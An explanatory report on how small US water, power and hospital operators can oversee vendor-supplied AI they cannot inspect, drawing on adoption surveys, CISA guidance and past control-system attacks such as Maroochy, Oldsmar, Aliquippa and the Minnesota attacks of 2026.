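# How small infrastructure operators can oversee vendor AI they cannot inspect

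## Small infrastructure operators and the AI they buy

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as drinking water, electricity, hospitals and communications. In the United States, much of it belongs to small organisations, such as a town that runs its own waterworks, a rural electric cooperative owned by its customers, or a county hospital with a few dozen beds. These operators now buy artificial intelligence (AI) or find it inside equipment they already own. They are responsible for the service, but very few of them can inspect the model.

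The example throughout this report is an illustrative water utility that has about 4,000 customers and draws its water from a river. Three plant staff run it and take turns on call at night, and the most senior of them also signs the contracts. The utility employs no IT specialists. At the start of treatment, a pump adds alum, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together so that the filters can catch them. Another pump adds chlorine, and larger ones lift the finished water to two storage tanks.

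The computers and devices that monitor or control this plant's physical processes are called operational technology (OT), as distinct from the information technology (IT) that handles bills and email. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, runs each pump by repeating a fixed program. It reads the tank level, starts the pump below one mark and stops it above another. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects the readings from all the PLCs on one screen, from which staff can also send commands. An integrator, a contractor that installs and connects control equipment, set all this up and still logs in remotely to maintain it. The staff call the integrator when problems occur, such as the screen freezing.

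*Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, a survey of US utilities, cites a 2020 figure that 93% of North American water utilities had SCADA. The paper distinguishes SCADA, which executes preprogrammed operations, from AI, which learns from data and produces predictions or recommendations.

### How many operators are this small

Nearly all US water systems are small. Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*, a report on a training pilot that Microsoft sponsored, counts 156,000 US public water systems and says that more than 97% serve fewer than 10,000 customers. That total includes schools, campgrounds and businesses with their own supply, so it overstates the number of town waterworks. Even so, the AI adoption survey found only 493 community systems in the federal database that serve 100,000 people or more.

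Electricity has fewer operators and a wider spread of sizes. In *Using AI to Benefit Co-op Operations* (2026), the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association (NRECA), the trade body for customer-owned power companies, reports that almost 500 co-ops use its cybersecurity programme, so the sector has at least that many. It also expects almost 20% of co-op employees to be eligible to retire by 2028. Town-owned electric utilities, a separate group, power about 2,000 towns and cities, according to the American Public Power Association's *AI and Utilities* (2026). The utilities in that magazine range from one in Greenville, Texas, with 18,000 meters to one in Arizona with 1.2 million electric customers.

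*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* weighted survey answers from 2,174 hospitals to represent all non-federal acute care hospitals in 2024. Half were small and 39% were rural. Perhaps more relevant, 31% belonged to no multi-hospital system. A small hospital in a large chain may have a head office with specialists to vet its software, whereas an independent one is closer to the example utility's position.

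### Four ways AI arrives

The simplest way for a small operator to get AI is to buy it. Suppose the example utility buys a dosing adviser, a program that recommends an alum dose based on the river's turbidity (cloudiness), temperature and flow. Like most small operators, the utility could not have built this itself. NRECA tells its members that building AI tools takes significant staff, capital and maintenance, and that most first attempts will probably use commercial products. The exceptions tend to be larger organizations that build tools for small ones. Dairyland Power Cooperative, for instance, built and maintains a text-generating assistant that its member co-ops can use. When operators buy a tool, they at least get to decide whether to adopt it, and sometimes they can oversee it afterwards with a manageable routine. The Greenville utility bought a customer-service chatbot, reviewed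 its answers daily for a few weeks and now reviews them quarterly.

AI can also come with equipment the operator already has or was going to buy anyway. The example utility's SCADA software gains a "pump health" alarm in a new release, and nobody at the plant thinks of this as adopting AI. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the fullest official guidance on the subject, notes that some OT devices now ship with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies, from seven countries including the United States. This way of acquiring AI is most common in hospitals. Among hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 80% had models from the developer of their electronic health record, according to the American Hospital Association's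 technology survey.

Staff also start using general assistants such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot on their own. One of the three employees at the example utility pastes in an alarm log and asks what it means. The American Public Power Association's magazine has several accounts of managers responding after staff had already started using AI. Greenville Utilities Commission in North Carolina began writing an AI policy in 2023 after noticing that employees already used such tools, and Sacramento's utility now blocks every AI tool that has not passed its internal review. Blocking requires someone who administers the computers, and at the example utility that person works for the integrator.

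Last, a contractor may use AI while providing a service. Salt River Project, the Arizona utility mentioned above, uses cameras to monitor its transmission lines for wildfire. The camera vendor provides round-the-clock support and vets the images used to train the system, and the utility's own emergency staff review the footage before they act. This division of labour is fairly clear, but it is much less clear when the example utility's integrator uses an AI coding tool to rewrite a PLC program. The utility's pumps then run on logic that AI helped write, although the utility has not bought any AI or signed anything about it.

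Operators can count on a chance to ask questions before the AI is in place only when they make a purchase, and much of the available advice assumes they have that chance.

### Where AI sits in the plant

Engineers commonly sort industrial equipment into levels using the Purdue Model, which puts physical devices at the bottom and office networks at the top. CISA sorts established and potential uses of AI by the same levels. The right-hand column below adds the example utility.

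| Level | Equipment | AI uses in the guidance | Example utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of data for training models or spotting deviations | Turbidity meter, alum pump |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a known safe state | PLC on the alum pump |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, control screens | Early warning of equipment faults | "Pump health" alarm |
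| 3: site-wide supervision | Databases of past readings | Maintenance prediction, recommendations to staff | Dosing adviser |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT | Language models and AI agents for business processes, analysis of exported OT data | General assistant |

According to the guidance, levels 0 to 3 typically use predictive machine learning, models that learn from past readings to forecast or classify. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, are typically used in the business levels. In a large company, different departments manage different levels, but in the example utility one desktop computer handles both levels 2 and 3. The staff member who pastes alarm logs into an assistant is manually moving data from level 2 to level 4.

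What the AI is allowed to do matters more for oversight than the level. Advisory AI makes recommendations that a person or a conventional controller acts on, while controlling AI changes settings or control logic directly. CISA draws nearly the same distinction, between "passive" and "active" AI, and is much warier of active AI because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. It advises operators to limit active control without a human in the loop, and says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

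A small change can turn advisory AI into controlling AI. The dosing adviser is advisory as long as plant staff enter the dose themselves. If the vendor offers a setting that sends the dose straight to the PLC, turning it on makes the adviser controlling AI. The change can also be gradual. After six months of sensible recommendations, a tired person on call may enter the dose without looking at the river, and then the human step is no longer a real check. The guidance lists this sort of overreliance as a risk, along with the loss of the skills needed to run equipment by hand. It also predicts that vendors will sell more devices with AI for "engineering and modifying control", so operators that now have only advisory AI may later have controlling AI as well.

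### What the adoption surveys measure

It is hard to say how many small operators already use AI. Most of the surveys reach larger organisations, and their questions differ too much for their figures to be compared directly.

*Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, the most careful of the water surveys, excluded small systems by design. It invited 366 utilities, each serving at least 100,000 people, and received 49 valid responses. Twelve of the 49 utilities (24%) had used some form of AI, but none had used it as a fully integrated, continuing application. Because the sample is small, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. The study also predates ChatGPT.

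Newer figures cover more people but are less informative about AI use. The American Water Works Association (AWWA), the main professional body in the field, surveyed the industry in late 2025. AWWA's *Infrastructure replacement, financing remain top challenges for water industry* (2026) reports that 56% of respondents expected at least some positive impact from generative AI, which produces text or images, and 49% said they had no policy governing AI use. Judging by Water Finance & Management's *Familiar issues top AWWA’s State of the Water Industry report*, the 2,171 respondents were volunteers and came disproportionately from larger systems. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026) includes a survey of 100 water and wastewater professionals that came closer to measuring use. It found that 2% of utilities were using AI "at scale", which excludes trials and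 chatbots.

Electric utilities mostly report interest in AI and plans to use it. At two NRECA conferences in 2024, 54% of survey respondents said they were interested in AI. Utility Dive reports on another survey, of 166 utility leaders, in which 42% planned targeted AI deployments within two years and 61% worried about a lack of AI talent. The investment arm of National Grid, a large investor-owned utility, ran that survey, and its head of investments concluded that utilities should partner with startups. Neither survey is strong evidence about a co-op with a handful of office staff.

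The best sample of small operators comes from a neighbouring sector, rural broadband. Telecompetitor's *Rural broadband providers expect AI to make a significant impact* reports a 2026 survey of 132 rural internet providers, some with fewer than 5,000 residential subscribers. Only 1% had built AI into core systems or workflows, while nearly half described their use as limited or informal and about half were experimenting. Most (82%) had no defined or formal AI plan, and the smallest providers were the least likely to have one. If small water and power utilities resemble these providers, which seems plausible though nobody has shown it, the typical small operator today uses some AI in the office and little in the plant, and has no formal plan for either.

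Estimates of how many hospitals use AI can depend heavily on how the question is worded. A 2025 survey of 972 rural healthcare staff and leaders found that 8% of rural community and critical access hospitals (a federal category for very small, remote ones) used "AI-driven analytics" for prediction. Healthcare Brew's *Rural healthcare crosses fingers for AI investment, reimbursement* (2025) compares this with the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, in which 65% of 2,547 hospitals used "AI or other predictive models". Part of the gap exists because the 8% figure covers only rural hospitals, and the association's figure for rural hospitals was 48% that year. Much of the remaining 40-point gap is probably due to the phrase "or other predictive models", which includes risk scores that hospitals have used for decades.

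Hospitals are also the only sector here with a direct comparison by size, and small hospitals trail large ones. In 2024, 27% of small hospitals had generative AI in their health record system, compared with 42% of large ones, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. Adoption then rose quickly. A later study, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, reports that 77% of all hospitals had generative AI in 2025 and 69% had predictive AI. Much of the rise came from ambient scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. According to the study, this is shifting the influence of third-party vendors. Brian Whitacre, an economist at Oklahoma State University, used the 2023 data to compare rural and urban hospitals. According to KGOU's *AI use is growing in healthcare* (2026),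 his work supports investment in hospitals that lack the money to evaluate AI and introduce it safely.

In all these surveys, people could report only the AI they knew about, a weakness that matters for oversight. The water researchers suspected that some utilities had answered "no" while AI was already embedded in their processes, and some of the people they contacted wrote back that they did not know how to answer. Low adoption figures could therefore mean either that operators have little AI or that they have not noticed what they have.

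### Oversight capacity

An operator has oversight capacity to the extent that it can know what its AI does, judge whether the AI is right, intervene in time, and stop using it. With the dosing adviser, *knowing* means being able to say which readings go in, what comes out, where the model runs and whether its output goes directly to the alum pump. *Judging* means having an independent way to tell a good dose from a bad one. Waterworks have long used the jar test for this, in which staff stir different doses into beakers of river water and see which clears best. *Intervening* means catching a bad dose before cloudy water gets through the filters. *Stopping* means going back to dosing by table and experience without harming the plant's operation. An operator can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a utility might be able to stop easily but have no idea, on a normal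 day, whether the recommended dose is any good.

The joint guidance from CISA includes tasks for operators under each of these headings. It is voluntary and has no separate provisions for small organisations.

Operators should keep an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them, and log the AI's inputs and outputs. They should have vendors explain how AI is embedded in a product and where the model is hosted, and ask for a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a piece of software. The example utility could list its purchased AI in an afternoon, but it would know to include the "pump health" alarm and the integrator's coding tool only if someone outside the utility mentioned them.

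Judging the AI's performance is harder. The guidance calls for tests on dedicated test equipment first, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in the live plant. Operators should also understand how often the AI raises false alarms or misses real faults, track performance indicators and hold regular reviews with the vendor. The example utility has one plant and no spare to test on, but it does have the jar test and three people who know the river. That kind of knowledge fits the guidance, which recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses.

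The guidance proposes supporting intervention with thresholds for safe behaviour, monitoring displays (ideally within the screens that staff already watch) and points at which a human must step in. These all depend on someone watching, but at two in the morning the example utility has one person on call, at home with a phone.

A small plant may be better placed than a large one to stop using its AI. The guidance calls for failsafe mechanisms that revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and for plans to bypass or replace the AI. Staff who dosed by hand last year can do it again this year, but they may not be able to after five years of following the AI's recommendations.

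The guidance puts all of this under a governance structure made up of senior leadership, including a chief information security officer; experts in OT, IT and AI; and a cybersecurity team. At the example utility, the same three people would fill every role except AI expert, which would stay vacant. By comparison, the municipal utility in Holland, Michigan, had a team of 11 work from July 2024 to June 2025 on guidelines for employee use of AI, mainly generative AI, according to the American Public Power Association's magazine.

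The Cyber Readiness Institute's pilot provides some evidence of how much extra work such operators can take on. It offered water utilities free training in the basics (passwords, software updates, phishing and file storage), plus a plan for incidents. Of 113 utilities that expressed interest, 72 began and 43 finished, and most needed significantly longer than the roughly six weeks planned. Some respondents described themselves as "the only employee" or relied entirely on outside IT vendors. When asked what might keep them from acting on the training, respondents most often named a lack of security personnel (26 responses) and a lack of funding (24).

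Large systems also took part and finished at similar rates, so the shortage of time is not limited to small ones. The institute claims that a personal coach made completion far more likely, 76.7% against 23.3%, but this does not fit its own numbers. Twelve of the 72 utilities had no coach, and 76.7% of the other 60 would be 46, more than the 43 that finished in total. The percentages do match the shares of finishers with a coach (33) and without one (10). If that is what they represent, uncoached utilities finished at a higher rate (10 of 12) than coached ones (33 of 60). The discrepancy does not affect the completion count. Roughly 40% of the utilities that volunteered for a free six-week course on passwords and phishing did not finish it, and following the AI guidance would take a good deal more work.

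The guidance does contain one piece of advice that suits a small operator well, which is to consider before adopting AI whether an established technology would meet the need and whether the organisation has the capacity to maintain an AI system at all. For the dosing adviser, the operator might decide to wait. But an operator can only decline AI that is sold as a separate purchase. When AI is built into equipment, the nearest equivalent is to turn the feature off, and the guidance advises operators to seek the ability to do so from the vendor.

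### The resource gap since 2024

People in the field already knew about this mismatch in June 2024, when the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together officials, researchers and representatives of five infrastructure sectors, including water and energy. In the resulting report, *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), participants repeatedly described a wide gap in resources between large and small providers. Small providers had less money and could not compete for people with AI skills. Their older, custom-built equipment produced little data for training a model. Some sectors had well-established forums for sharing information, while others did not. Small providers also had little voice in setting standards, so the standards might require things they could not do. These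 were the participants' considered views, and the workshop did not measure any of these differences.

The report predicted that AI would concentrate among the best-funded organisations, and the hospital figures fit that so far. But two of the obstacles it described, money and data, applied mainly to AI that an operator commissions and trains for its own site. A general assistant needs neither, and a feature in a software release arrives whether or not the operator has a budget for AI. Small operators can therefore acquire AI more easily than before, but overseeing it has not become much easier.

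Forums and written advice have improved most. NRECA now offers its members a sample AI policy, a course for directors and an online community, and the town-owned utilities are starting their own discussion group. In the water sector, Water Canada's *It's a People Project* (2026) argues for putting the workforce first and points to two publications from this year, a global study of generative AI by the Water Research Foundation and an AI adoption framework for the industry. The joint guidance of December 2025 adds to this advice. It is less clear that small operators have gained more of a say. The joint guidance names BP and five technology and security companies as contributors, along with Australian infrastructure organisations that it does not identify.

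Staffing does not appear to have improved. In *Evolving water challenges drive innovation*, a 2026 survey by the engineering consultancy Black & Veatch, 71% of water utilities cited staffing as a barrier. Smart Cities Dive reports that nearly a quarter of small systems in the AWWA survey said they had little or no ability to implement cybersecurity practices. The Cyber Readiness Institute concluded from its pilot that free materials are not enough without people to help put them into practice. It made this case while CISA was cutting funds for organisations that provide such help.

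## What control-system failures show about relying on vendors

Small operators depended on equipment that contractors had chosen, installed and connected long before anyone sold them AI. When that equipment failed, investigators sometimes published what the operator had and had not known about it. Three older incidents and a wave of attacks in July 2026, all involving conventional control systems, are the closest available evidence on how vendor AI might go wrong at a small plant. Because they are all known failures, they cannot show how often relying on a vendor ends badly.

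### Maroochy Shire, 2000

Maroochy Shire, a district of about 120,000 people in Queensland, Australia, had 142 sewage pumping stations. A supplier called Hunter Watertech installed a small computer in each one to start and stop the pumps and exchange commands and alarms with a central control room by two-way radio. Abrams and Weiss's *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* reconstructs the later attack on this system, mainly from court records.

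From 9 February 2000, pumps did not run when they should have, alarms did not reach the central computer, and stations lost contact with it. The utility first blamed installation errors, which was reasonable because the system had been installed recently. But reinstalling all the software did not help, and station settings kept changing in ways the system could not have produced automatically.

A Hunter Watertech employee named Yager found the cause by recording the radio traffic. False messages seemed to come from pumping station 14, but when he visited the station, its equipment worked properly and showed no signs of tampering. He changed the real station's number to 3, so any further message from "station 14" had to be fake. On 16 March, five weeks after the first faults, he exchanged messages with the intruder and briefly blocked them. Then his own computer lost access to the network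 for a while, and the intruder came back as station 1.

The intruder was Vitek Boden, who had been Hunter Watertech's site supervisor on the project until December 1999. The council had since turned him down for a job. Police stopped his car on 23 April and found one of the supplier's station computers, a radio set to the council's frequencies, and a laptop with the supplier's configuration program. His commands had caused about 800,000 litres of raw sewage to spill into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. Until his arrest, the utility kept the sewers working by sending technicians to correct each affected station.

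The council did not know which devices could transmit on its radio network, or that one of its supplier's units was in someone's car. Trial witnesses said the intruder knew the system in more detail than the council's technical staff probably did. Abrams and Weiss found no sign that the contract gave Hunter Watertech any cybersecurity duties, and judged that the equipment logged too little for a diagnosis. Boden argued in court that malfunctions or staff errors could explain some of the messages, and the evidence against this came from engineers who had worked for the supplier.

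So the council needed its supplier, Hunter Watertech, to find the fault as well as provide the equipment. This worked because the supplier was also a victim. If the company's product had been to blame, the council would have relied on the company to say so.

### Oldsmar, 2021

Staff at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, could connect to it using TeamViewer, a common program for controlling a computer remotely. According to a Massachusetts state warning that BGR quotes, all the staff's computers were connected to the SCADA system and shared one password for remote access.

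On the morning of 5 February 2021, an employee at a U.S. water treatment plant reportedly saw someone log in remotely and ignored it, because colleagues often logged in that way. At about 1:30 p.m., the setting for sodium hydroxide (lye, which controls the water's acidity) jumped from 100 parts per million to 11,000. The employee changed it back, and treatment continued as normal. Six days later, CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* (2021) described the event as an intrusion by unidentified attackers, who possibly used the remote-access program TeamViewer.

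That account is now in doubt. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* reports that the FBI could not confirm a targeted intrusion. Al Braithwaite, the former city manager, said that the employee praised for catching the change had probably made it. WaterISAC, the water sector's clearing house for information on security threats, had suggested early on that someone might have meant to enter 110 or 111 and left in extra zeros. Braithwaite's version is also unproven. The FBI statement does not identify who made the change, and the sheriff's office told WTSP that its investigation was still open.

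A record of who had connected, from where, and which computer sent the new setting would probably have settled the question within a day. With a shared password, even a complete log of remote sessions could have shown that somebody connected, but not who.

Without knowing whether an intrusion or a typing error had caused the incident, the city could not tell which weakness to fix first. It would need to tighten remote access if there had been an intrusion, or make the control screen reject absurd values if someone had mistyped. CISA also recommended physical limits that would help in both cases, such as a chemical pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose. Meanwhile, CISA's director cited the incident in support of a $1 billion grant programme, and an EPA (Environmental Protection Agency) official mentioned it when announcing new cybersecurity rules for water systems.

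### Aliquippa, 2023

The Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, in western Pennsylvania, had 6,615 drinking-water customers, according to Duo's *CISA: Threat Actors Targeting Unitronics Devices Used in Water Facilities*. That makes it the closest of these cases to the example utility. It used a PLC with a built-in screen from the Israeli manufacturer Unitronics, which shipped these devices with the default password "1111". CISA's *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023) concluded that the attackers probably exploited poor password security and the device's exposure to the internet.

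This fault was obvious because the attackers put a message on the screens of the devices they took over, announcing the hack and declaring all Israeli-made equipment a target. The water authority took the affected system offline and switched to manual operation, with no known risk to the drinking water, according to a notice from the Government of British Columbia.

The FBI and CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023, updated 2024) attributes the Aliquippa attack and many others to a group affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). The group compromised at least 75 devices in the United States, including at least 34 in water and wastewater. It replaced the PLC's program with one that had no inputs or outputs, so the controller could no longer control equipment. It also renamed devices, changed the port used for remote connections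 and set the software back to an older version. Owners then could not connect to repair the damage until they matched the old version or reset the device to its factory state. A factory reset restores the hardware, but the owner still needs a copy of the original program.

The same advisory notes that other companies may sell these PLCs under their own brand names. A utility that read the warning and searched its cabinets for the word "Unitronics" could have missed an affected device.

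Responsibility for the password was also shared. The manufacturer shipped the default, whoever set up the device left it in place, and the authority ran the device that way. Unitronics later released a software fix, and the agencies told operators to confirm that their third-party vendors had applied the recommended protections. A utility like the one in the example would have to ask its integrator, and there may be nobody at the plant who can check the answer.

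### The attacks of July 2026

In April 2026 the agencies warned water systems again, reporting Iranian-affiliated attacks on internet-connected PLCs. EPA (2026) told utilities that the remedies were often changes in procedure rather than expensive hardware. On 22 July the agencies updated their advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI and CISA, 2026), and named several PLC models from Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Siemens.

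Four days later, on 26 and 27 July, attackers struck more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The attacks involved older Rockwell controllers, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400, which the advisory had not named. The advisory did warn that any PLC exposed to the internet was potentially at risk, but a busy utility that checked its equipment only against the listed models would have found nothing to worry about.

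The best-documented victim is Braham, a city of about 1,700 people. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) describes how a water operator found one Monday morning that the treatment plant's pump was not working. Crews took the plant offline to look for the cause, and the city asked residents to use less water while it drew on its water tower. Attackers had got into the control system and turned off the well. *Cyberattack targets Minnesota cities' water systems* (MPR News, 2026) reports that staff had it running again within an hour and a half. In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, the trouble affected only equipment connected by cellular modem, and crews worked manually until communications returned.

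More than a week after the pump was restored, Braham was still keeping its plant off the internet and running it manually, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). One of the city's two public works employees had to be inside the plant to change anything. The mayor said that another employee or new security technology would strain the budget.

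The attackers reached PLCs over the internet and changed their network addresses and passwords, and staff could no longer monitor or control the equipment. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists pressure loss and flooding among the effects. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. The harm to each utility depended partly on whether it could switch to manual operation.

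CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems, across at least 12 states, that attackers had targeted in July. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) also reports that the agency said none of the attacks caused significant disruption. That is hard to reconcile with the alert CISA (2026) issued on 30 July, which said the activity had led to boil-water notices and sustained manual operation. The harm seems to have been local and mostly brief, though not trivial for the places affected.

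It is still uncertain who did it. Some intelligence officials told reporters that they suspected Iran. *Recent Cyber Attacks on U.S. Water Systems*, a joint notice to small utilities from the National Rural Water Association and CISA, notes that the timing coincided with the Iranian-affiliated campaign but describes attribution as pending. In late August, *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reported that officials had still made no formal attribution.

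CISA's notices are more definite about how the attackers got in. Most of the affected systems were PLCs, many of them wired directly to a cellular modem with no firewall or gateway in between. Such modems are convenient for reaching a distant well or tower, but the 30 July alert warned that operators, vendors or integrators might have installed undocumented modems that routine scans miss. The FBI and EPA added that several victims had similar network setups from third parties. If one contractor builds the same setup for many customers, an attacker who can enter one can probably enter the rest.

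CISA followed up on 21 August with guidance on reducing exposure. According to Paganini's summary, utilities should first check which of their systems are visible from the internet, using either public search engines for connected devices, such as Shodan and Censys, or CISA's free scanning service. They should then remove any remote access they do not need. Any remaining remote access should go through a central gateway, with individual credentials and a second proof of identity at login, and someone should monitor the traffic.

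### The mechanism the cases share

In each case someone could reach the control equipment remotely, and the operator had no routine for checking who had access. The connection usually existed for a good reason. Maroochy's stations needed radio because they were spread over more than 1,000 square kilometres, and Oldsmar's staff used remote access to respond to alarms.

In the fuller version of this pattern, others installed the equipment, it is missing from the operator's inventory, its remote access was left open, and nobody is assigned to check it. The undocumented modems of 2026 fit best. Maroochy fits only in part, since the council knew about its pumping stations but not about the spare computer that could imitate them. For Aliquippa, the federal notices establish the open connection and the weak password but do not identify the installer. Oldsmar fits least well because its staff knew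 about TeamViewer and used it every day. They lacked a way to tell one user from another.

The most useful lesson for a small operator may be that no one was assigned responsibility. Changing a password takes minutes and no special expertise, but the manufacturer, the integrator and the utility can each assume that another has done it. The example utility could list every remote connection in its plant and name one party responsible for each. If that party is the integrator, the utility can ask for written confirmation and for its own copy of every PLC program. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) advises that the integrator should not hold the only copy of a utility's code and backups.

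### What carries over to AI

These cases involve attackers, whereas AI can fail without one. In both situations, the operator is responsible for a system that someone else built and can still access.

Utilities need an inventory of their AI too, but a scan or a walk around the plant will not find AI such as the "pump health" alarm, as it can an exposed PLC or a modem. AI can also be sold under another company's name, as the rebranded Unitronics devices were. The company that sells the dosing adviser may rent the underlying model from another firm, and if that firm announces a defect, the utility will not recognise the name.

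Access control applies to vendor AI almost unchanged. A dosing adviser that runs on the vendor's servers needs a connection to the plant, so the operator has one more route to put behind the gateway and one more set of accounts to review. The agencies also recommend a physical protection that suits small plants. Many PLCs have a key switch that blocks remote changes to the program when it is set to "run". This would stop an integrator's AI coding tool, or anyone misusing it, from rewriting the pump logic unannounced, but a controlling AI could still send a bad dose setting because a PLC in run mode accepts new settings from the SCADA system.

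Records matter even more with AI. If the Oldsmar plant had let an AI set the lye dose, investigators would have had to consider the model as a possible cause, along with an intruder and a mistyped number. To find out which was responsible, they would need the log of inputs and outputs that the joint guidance on AI recommends, plus a record of the AI's version and who was connected. Few small plants are likely to have such a log unless they ask for it when they buy the system.

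Manual fallback also applies to vendor AI, and it did more than anything else to keep water flowing in 2026. But Braham's experience shows its limits, since running a plant by hand for weeks takes staff time that a two-person department hardly has.

Detection carries over less well. A stopped pump and a defaced screen are obvious to anyone in the building. An AI that recommends slightly too little alum gives no such sign, and its error could pass for a change in the river, much as Boden's sabotage passed for bad installation. The nearest precedent is in the July advisory. At one victim, attackers left in place the program logic that kept the equipment working and added logic that overrode its safe operating limits. The agencies also found changes that disabled alarms and shutdowns, so a system could drift into an unsafe state without any warning to staff. (Some press accounts attach this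 detail to the Minnesota wave, but it comes from the earlier campaign.)

### Comparing a program with a known good copy

To detect that kind of hidden change, the agencies recommend comparing the program running on a PLC with a known good copy. The method has worked in practice. The FBI and EPA say at least one organisation attacked in July discovered altered program files after noticing discrepancies in the logic across several sites.

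Engineers can check PLC programs by reading them because most people write them in ladder logic, a notation laid out like a ladder, with conditions on the left of each rung and an action on the right. At the example utility, one rung might start the pump if the tank is below three metres and no fault signal is present. An engineer can compare the running program with the approved one, find the rung that differs and work out what the difference will do. They can also predict how the pump will behave at a tank level that has never occurred.

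The comparison is difficult in practice. The attackers in the earlier campaign hid some changes in reusable modules, blocks of code that the main program calls, so someone who read only the main rungs would miss them. A backup may itself contain the malicious logic. If the example utility's three employees can't read ladder logic, they would need the integrator or, preferably, an engineer with no stake in the answer. But they could hire such an engineer, who would be able to get a definite answer from the program.

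A learned model gives the utility much less to check. If the model's file is on a computer at the plant, the utility can at least use a checksum to confirm that nobody has altered it. A checksum is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and it will almost certainly change if the file does. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the utility has no file to check and must rely on the vendor to say whether the model has changed.

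Even a matching checksum would show only that the model has not changed. With ladder logic, "known good" means that an engineer has read the program and agreed with what it does. Nobody can read most learned models like this, because their behaviour comes from thousands or billions of numbers set during training, and no single number corresponds to a rule about pumps or alum. Someone has to give such a model readings from an unusually cold and muddy river to find out what it will recommend for one. Its approved copy is therefore "good" only in the sense that it did well on the cases somebody tried.

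However, the contrast depends on the type of model and where the AI is used. Some dosing tools could be little more than a formula that multiplies turbidity, temperature and flow by fixed weights, which an engineer could check on one page. When an integrator uses an AI coding tool to write a PLC program, the result is still ladder logic, and an independent engineer can read every rung before the pumps run on it. If a utility is offered the same improvement as either a rewritten PLC program or a model that adjusts the pumps live, it would give up that check by choosing the model.

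## What a buyer can learn about AI it cannot inspect

A utility that cannot inspect a learned model can still collect evidence about it, both from the vendor and by watching or testing the product. The table lists seven kinds of evidence, starting with those furthest from the model, as they would apply to the example utility's dosing adviser.

| Evidence | What the utility can learn | What stays unknown | Skill needed |
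|---|---|---|---|
| Sales claims | What the vendor wants buyers to expect | Whether the adviser works | Careful reading |
| Documentation | Intended use, required readings, stated limits | Whether the stated limits are complete | Knowledge of the plant |
| Vendor test reports | How the adviser did on the vendor's data | How it will do on this river | Some statistics |
| Component lists | Which software, and sometimes which model, is inside | How well the parts work | Software security, probably the integrator's |
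| Inputs and outputs | How the adviser responds to the cases somebody tries | How it responds to other cases, and why | Knowledge of the plant, plus statistics for error rates |
| Decision logs | What the adviser recommended at a given moment, and from which readings | Whether the recommendation was right | Orderly records and a spreadsheet |
| Model internals | Some causes of its behaviour and some hidden faults | Its behaviour in every case | Machine-learning specialists |

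Evidence lower in the table is not always more useful to a small operator. Three people who have compared a year of the adviser's recommendations with their own jar tests probably know more about whether to trust it than a specialist who has examined the model but never treated river water.

### What vendors supply

Suppose the adviser is advertised as cutting alum use by "up to 20%". That would be true even if one plant once saved 20% and all the others saved nothing. The staff can still ask which plants the figure comes from, how many months it covers, and what the savings were compared with.

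Documentation is more useful because it can rule a product out. If the manual shows that the vendor trained the adviser on rivers with turbidity up to 50 units, and the example river reaches 200 after a storm, the staff can tell without any mathematics that the adviser was not trained on the conditions in which they most want help. But the vendor decides what goes into the manual and may not know all of the adviser's limits. CISA therefore recommends that vendors tell customers whenever they find signs that an AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, in addition to sending the usual notices about security flaws.

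The numbers in test reports are easy to misread when the event is rare. Suppose a vendor reports that its "pump health" alarm is 98% accurate, and that the pump has a real fault on one day in 500. Over 5,000 days there would be 10 faults. An alarm that catches 9 of them and goes off wrongly on 2% of the other days produces about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. The 98% is still correct, since the alarm gives the right answer on about 4,900 of the 5,000 days, but an alarm that never went off would score 99.8%.

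This is why CISA advises operators to compare an AI's false alarms with how often real faults occur. A useful report lists false alarms and missed faults separately and describes the sites and period the tests covered. CISA also suggests finding out whether the vendor tested the product with what it will depend on, such as the operating system version. At the example utility, that means the version on the control room's one desktop computer.

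### Component lists

A software bill of materials is most useful when someone announces a defect in a component. The operator can search the list for the component's name instead of guessing what the product contains, as owners of rebranded Unitronics controllers had to.

According to CISA, the minimum contents of a software component list are the same for AI as for any other software, although a G7 working group has discussed extra elements that would describe AI systems. A vendor could therefore supply an acceptable list that names every code library but gives little information about the model, the part that matters most.

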